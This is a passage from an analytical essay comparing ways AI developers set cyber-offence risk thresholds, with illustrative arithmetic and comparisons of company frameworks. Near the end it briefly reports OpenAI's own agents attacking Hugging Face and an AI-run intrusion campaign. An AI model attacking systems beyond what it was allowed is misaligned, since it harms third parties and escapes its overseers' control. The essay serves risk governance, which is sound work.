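| Add up the cost of the stages | Google's cost survey and its former tenfold threshold | How much cheaper an attack becomes |
| Multiply the reliability of the steps | AISI's simulated networks and Google's end-to-end challenges | How often an attack succeeds |
| Find the slowest stage | Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign | How many attacks a group can run |
| Act on any one capability | OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Whether one ability is dangerous by itself |

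The rules can give different results for the same model. A model that built perfect exploits and did nothing else could reach OpenAI's threshold, yet it would cut the cost of an average attack by little more than a third and fail every end-to-end test. The worked examples below are illustrations, not measurements of real models.

### Adding up costs

The cost rule treats the cost of an attack as the sum of its stages. If AI makes a stage cheaper by some factor, an analyst divides that stage's share of the cost by the factor, then adds up the results:

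new cost ÷ old cost = (share 1 ÷ factor 1) + (share 2 ÷ factor 2) + … + (share 7 ÷ factor 7)

If a stage accounts for 40% of an attack's cost and a model cuts that stage's cost to a quarter, the stage now costs 10% of the old total, and the whole attack costs 70% of what it did before.

The figures below apply this formula to the average shares from Google's survey, scaled to 100% because they add up to 100.46%. Each row sets one more stage's share to zero, starting with the largest.

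| Stages made free | Share of the old cost left | Total cost falls by a factor of |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weaponization | 64% | 1.6 |
| Also reconnaissance | 45% | 2.2 |
| Also actions on objectives | 28% | 3.6 |
| Also exploitation | 18% | 5.6 |
| Also delivery | 10% | 10.5 |

By this measure, a model would have had to make five of the seven stages free to reach Google's former threshold of a tenfold cut. Even making both weaponization and reconnaissance ten times cheaper would only halve the total. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. As one part of a job gets faster, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time. The pattern also makes the last improvements more valuable. Delivery accounts for only 8% of the average cost, but once four other stages are free, making it free too removes almost half of what remains.

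A single attack can differ greatly from the average. In the survey, the actions-on-objectives stage took an average of 17.60% of resources with SolarWinds included and 11.00% without it. If these averages cover all thirteen attacks, as the total of about 100% suggests, the stage took about 97% of the resources in the SolarWinds attack (13 × 17.60 − 12 × 11.00 = 96.8). Eliminating the resources needed for that stage would have cut the attack's total about thirtyfold, while eliminating those needed for the other six stages would have cut it by only about 3%.

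The bridge thieves are at the other extreme. Free weaponization cuts their costs nearly eightfold, compared with 1.6 times for the average attack.

How much a gain at one stage saves also depends on the type of attack. Rodriguez and colleagues found that bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in major data breaches, such as those at Equifax and Marriott, than in other attacks. If all seven stages cost the same, making one free would save only a seventh of the total. The thirteen attacks in the survey had 34 bottlenecks, an average of between two and three each, so relieving one will often leave another.

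### Multiplying reliability

An attack may be cheap and still fail. If every step has to work and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of each step multiplied together. Over 32 equal steps, the number in AISI's simulated corporate network, the results are:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---:|---:|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

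Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% is a small gain per step, but it nearly quadruples the model's chance of completing the whole chain. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of Google's twelve hard single-stage challenges but none of the thirteen end-to-end ones.

Real steps are rarely independent, and attackers can often retry a failed step. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack and succeeds at each step 80% of the time. With one attempt per step, it would finish fewer than one attack in a thousand. With up to three independent attempts per step, it would get through each step 99.2% of the time and finish 77% of its attacks. But failed attempts can expose the attacker. If defenders notice one failed attempt in ten and end the attack when they do, the model would finish only 38% of its attacks.

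Retries also help only if the model tries something different. Rodriguez and colleagues observed that Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to get stuck in loops, trying minor variations of the same idea. If a model fails on 20% of targets because it does not understand a certain kind of system, its success rate will still be 80% after three attempts.

Linked failures can also make a whole attack more likely to succeed than multiplying the step success rates suggests. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model completes all of them on 95% of networks and none of them on the other 5%. Its success rate is 95% at each step and 95% for the whole attack, but multiplying the step rates gives 19%. A developer with scores for each step therefore can't calculate the overall success rate without knowing whether the failures happen on the same targets.

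AISI avoids this problem by testing the whole attack at once. Its results suggest that the steps are not equally difficult either. If they were equally difficult and independent, a model that finished three of ten runs would complete about 12 steps on average in the other seven. Mythos Preview averaged about 18, although seven runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Finding the slowest stage

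Some attackers care more about how many attacks they can run than about any single one. Suppose a gang can research 50 targets a week, break into 4, and sort the stolen files from 20, so it completes 4 thefts a week. If a model raises break-ins to 40 a week, the gang completes 20 thefts, because sorting the files is now the slowest stage. A tenfold gain at one stage produces a fivefold gain overall. If the model had instead let the gang research 500 targets a week, the gang would still complete only 4 thefts.

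GTG-1002 worked somewhat like this, since human checking and approval probably limited how many intrusions the group could run.

This rule suits criminals who rob many similar companies, but it is of little use for a single attack on a power grid, where the attackers need only one success and can wait for it.

### Acting on any one capability

The simplest rule is to set a threshold for each dangerous ability and act when a model reaches any one of them. This rule has the considerable advantage of not requiring an estimate of how the stages fit together, which is hard to make.

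It can also pick the wrong model. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a developer acts once a model can do any one of them at least 80% of the time:

| | Building an exploit | Deceiving staff | Moving through the network | Finding the right files | Whole attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |

Only Model A crosses the threshold, although Model B would complete far more attacks on its own. A developer could catch Model B by adding a separate trigger for completing whole attacks, as OpenAI does. Model A still matters because a skilled group could do the other three stages itself and use the model only for the exploit.

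### When attackers change the plan

The attackers considered so far keep the same plan and use AI to carry it out better. Real attackers can also substitute one stage for another, shifting effort from hard stages to those AI has made easy.

For example, the bridge thieves could steal the bid without involving Ruth by finding an unknown flaw in the firm's file server. Suppose the research to find the flaw would cost $90,000 and everything else $5,000. This plan would cost $95,000 in total, so the thieves use the $46,000 email plan instead. Then a model makes the research 20 times cheaper. The server plan now costs $9,500, and the thieves switch to it. Their costs have fallen almost fivefold, but an analyst who applied the cost rule to the email plan would find no saving, because that plan doesn't include the research.

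The basket of typical attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues propose would understate how much AI lowers costs, because attackers would switch to whichever attacks became cheaper. A fixed basket of goods overstates inflation in a similar way, because shoppers buy less of whatever becomes expensive. Updating the basket from observed attacks would help only after attackers had switched.

Substitution affects the other rules too. If attackers can try two independent ways past a step and each works 60% of the time, they get past it 84% of the time, so testing only one method underestimates their success rate. The gang that robs 20 companies a week could move the people who used to do the break-ins to sorting files. If that raised the number of targets they could sort from 20 a week to 30, the gang would complete 30 thefts a week.

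An any-one-capability threshold has different weaknesses. It requires listing every dangerous ability in advance, and attackers might switch to one that isn't on the list. A model might also cross the threshold by doing something attackers could already do with a free tool, which would be a false alarm.

### Different attackers, different harms

The same gain can also help one attacker a great deal and another not at all. Suppose an attack has five steps. An expert succeeds at each step 90% of the time and so completes the attack 59% of the time. A beginner is just as good at four of the steps but succeeds at the fifth only 1% of the time, and so completes the attack less than 1% of the time. A model that can do the fifth step 80% of the time raises the beginner's chance of completing the attack to 52% but doesn't help the expert, who already succeeds at that step 90% of the time.

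Adding up the costs of the stages can understate how much a model helps a beginner. Google's survey estimated the cost of every stage as though a Google expert would do it, but a beginner may be unable to do a stage however many days he spends on it. He might hire someone, if he knows whom to ask and can trust them, but that could cost much more than the survey suggests, and a model that supplied the missing skill could save him much more too. The slowest-stage rule handles this case better, because a group that can handle no targets at one stage completes no attacks, but the analyst still has to choose which group to measure.

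Scale and sophistication are also hard to capture in one measure. Ten thousand thefts of $2,000 do as much financial damage as one theft of $20 million, but they harm different people and call for different defences. The slowest-stage rule mostly measures scale. Multiplying the reliability of each stage shows whether a particular attack would work, which matters more for rare, sophisticated attacks. Lower costs could mean more attacks or better ones, and the cost rule cannot distinguish them.

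OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes both dangers in its definition of cyber offence, which is the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to start or by increasing the impact they could have. The distinction affects how much warning a developer gets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that the developer will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. That is plausible for fraud, which tends to grow, but it is less reassuring about a group that uses a model for one carefully prepared attack.

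### When defenders adapt

Defenders can undo some of a gain at one stage by strengthening other stages. If AI made weaponization free, defenders could restore the average attack's original cost by making delivery a little over five times as expensive. If an attack had 32 steps, each 99% reliable, a defence that cut one step's reliability to 50% would lower the chance of completing the attack from 72% to 37%. If the robbers could sort the files of only 5 companies a week instead of 20, they would complete 5 thefts, one more than the 4 they completed before they had AI.

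These examples are encouraging, but defenders have to find the right stage and pay for the improvement at every company that needs it, and attackers can target any company that hasn't made it. A developer that counts on defenders adapting should therefore consider how long that will take. The backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software suggests that it can be slow.

OpenAI ties its threshold to well-protected targets, so the standard rises as defences improve. But a model can stay below that threshold even if it can be used to steal from anyone with poor protection.

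### How six companies set their thresholds

The companies combine these considerations quite differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of six members of the Forum, an industry body for AI developers. In paraphrase, they are:

| Company | What the threshold covers | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help with finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools offer | Moderately skilled |
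| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | Three outcomes: an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | None |
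| Microsoft | Four levels, from Low to Critical, that rise from gathering public information to new strategies against hardened targets | Mostly low-skilled, with experts included at Critical |
| OpenAI | Two levels, each with a route for whole attacks and a route for vulnerabilities | None |

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus around the dangers of models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that can carry out whole attacks alone. The six definitions support this only loosely. Only two mention the attacker's skill, and only Meta's and OpenAI's explicitly require an attack from start to finish. The companies agree more about new vulnerabilities, which all of them except Google name.

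Amazon and Google also use different baselines. Amazon compares a new model with publicly available tools, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 without AI, $20,000 with a rival's public model and $15,000 with the new one. The new model cuts the cost by 85% compared with no AI, but by 25% compared with the rival's model. If the rival's model counts as a publicly available tool, Amazon could reasonably find that the new model adds little, while Google would count the whole $85,000 saving.

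Meta's definition is unusual because it takes defenders into account. A model that finds a critical flaw would not meet Meta's second outcome if defenders could reliably find and patch the flaw first. Meta also names fraud, which most of the others leave out. Microsoft mentions deception at its Medium level and is the only company to name expert attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally neglect such attackers, even though they may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that they may gain less from AI at first and pay more attention to international norms.

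Vague words make the thresholds harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must decide for themselves how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that best practice in security is unsettled. It also leaves open whether small gains to many beginners should count the same as a large gain to one attacker.

The Forum recommends testing models at several bottlenecks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, and gaining further access inside a system. It also recommends testing whether a model can autonomously attack a hardened target. It says developers should judge the results together, as a "constellation of factors." This is sensible because the abilities can reinforce each other. But if each of the five tests had a yes-or-no result, there would be 32 possible outcomes, and the Forum does not specify which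 would cross a threshold. It says the field doesn't yet know what combination of evidence is enough.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

The Forum published its report on 13 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect eleven days later. Its table lists four capability thresholds, with no separate threshold for cyber. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns models that could automate or greatly accelerate research. Version 3.1 later made two minor wording changes, which Anthropic said did not significantly alter the policy.

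The research threshold could cover cyberattacks indirectly. For models that reach it, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But a model could be very good at breaking into computers without ever reaching the threshold, because the threshold depends on the model's ability to do research.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so it asks for arguments about the overall risk. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also plans to publish regular reports on how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. This approach can account for everything the four rules leave out, including an agent's ability to link the stages by itself, but outsiders can't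 tell in advance what would make the company act.

### One threshold or several?

The best argument for a single threshold is that it gives a developer a clear trigger for action. OpenAI could tighten its controls on Astra as soon as it suspected a Critical capability, without first agreeing on how dangerous the model was to each kind of victim. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft, also apply to the whole model and can't be limited to the part that writes exploits.

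But a single threshold is clear only if its definition is clear, and Google doesn't quantify "severe" harm in its definition. Astra is also an imperfect example, because OpenAI might have strengthened its safeguards in August 2026 even without the threshold. OpenAI gave a second reason for doing so, which was the attack on Hugging Face by its own agents.

The case for several thresholds is that different dangers arrive at different times and need different responses. A developer could set thresholds by type of attacker, as Microsoft partly does. Refusals and identity checks may stop a beginner, while a spy agency might try to steal the model, which calls for better security. A developer could also set thresholds by type of attack, as Meta does. Mass fraud may show up in patterns of use across many accounts, whereas an attack on a power grid may involve only one account. Thresholds for separate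 stages of an attack allow an even narrower response. If a model is dangerous mainly because it builds exploits, a developer can restrict that ability and leave the model's other abilities available.

More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If six independent tests each wrongly flag a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one will flag it 47% of the time. The developer could raise each threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss dangerous models more often. Thresholds for separate stages would also miss Model B, which is fairly good at everything, and could miss an agent whose main strength is orchestration.

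Using several triggers for one decision seems better than either extreme. Google's method for defining thresholds could already support this. It identifies the main paths to severe harm, then looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. A developer could publish a separate set for each path and strengthen its safeguards when a model had all the capabilities in any one set.

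Each attack path would use the rule that suits it. The threshold for a beginner attacking a hospital might require the model to perform reliably from start to finish, because the beginner can't fix its mistakes. The threshold for experts attacking a power grid might require only that the model produce new exploits, since the experts can do the rest. For mass fraud, the developer would look at how many victims a small group could handle in a week. The developer wouldn't have to add a beginner's success rate to an expert's savings, but would still need to test whole attacks to catch abilities that the separate measures missed.

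This would still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the paths and decide what level of reliability or number of victims is too high. But those choices would be public before the model existed. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview shows that a company can act without a cyber threshold. If Anthropic had set one, outsiders could have checked whether it acted when it had said it would.
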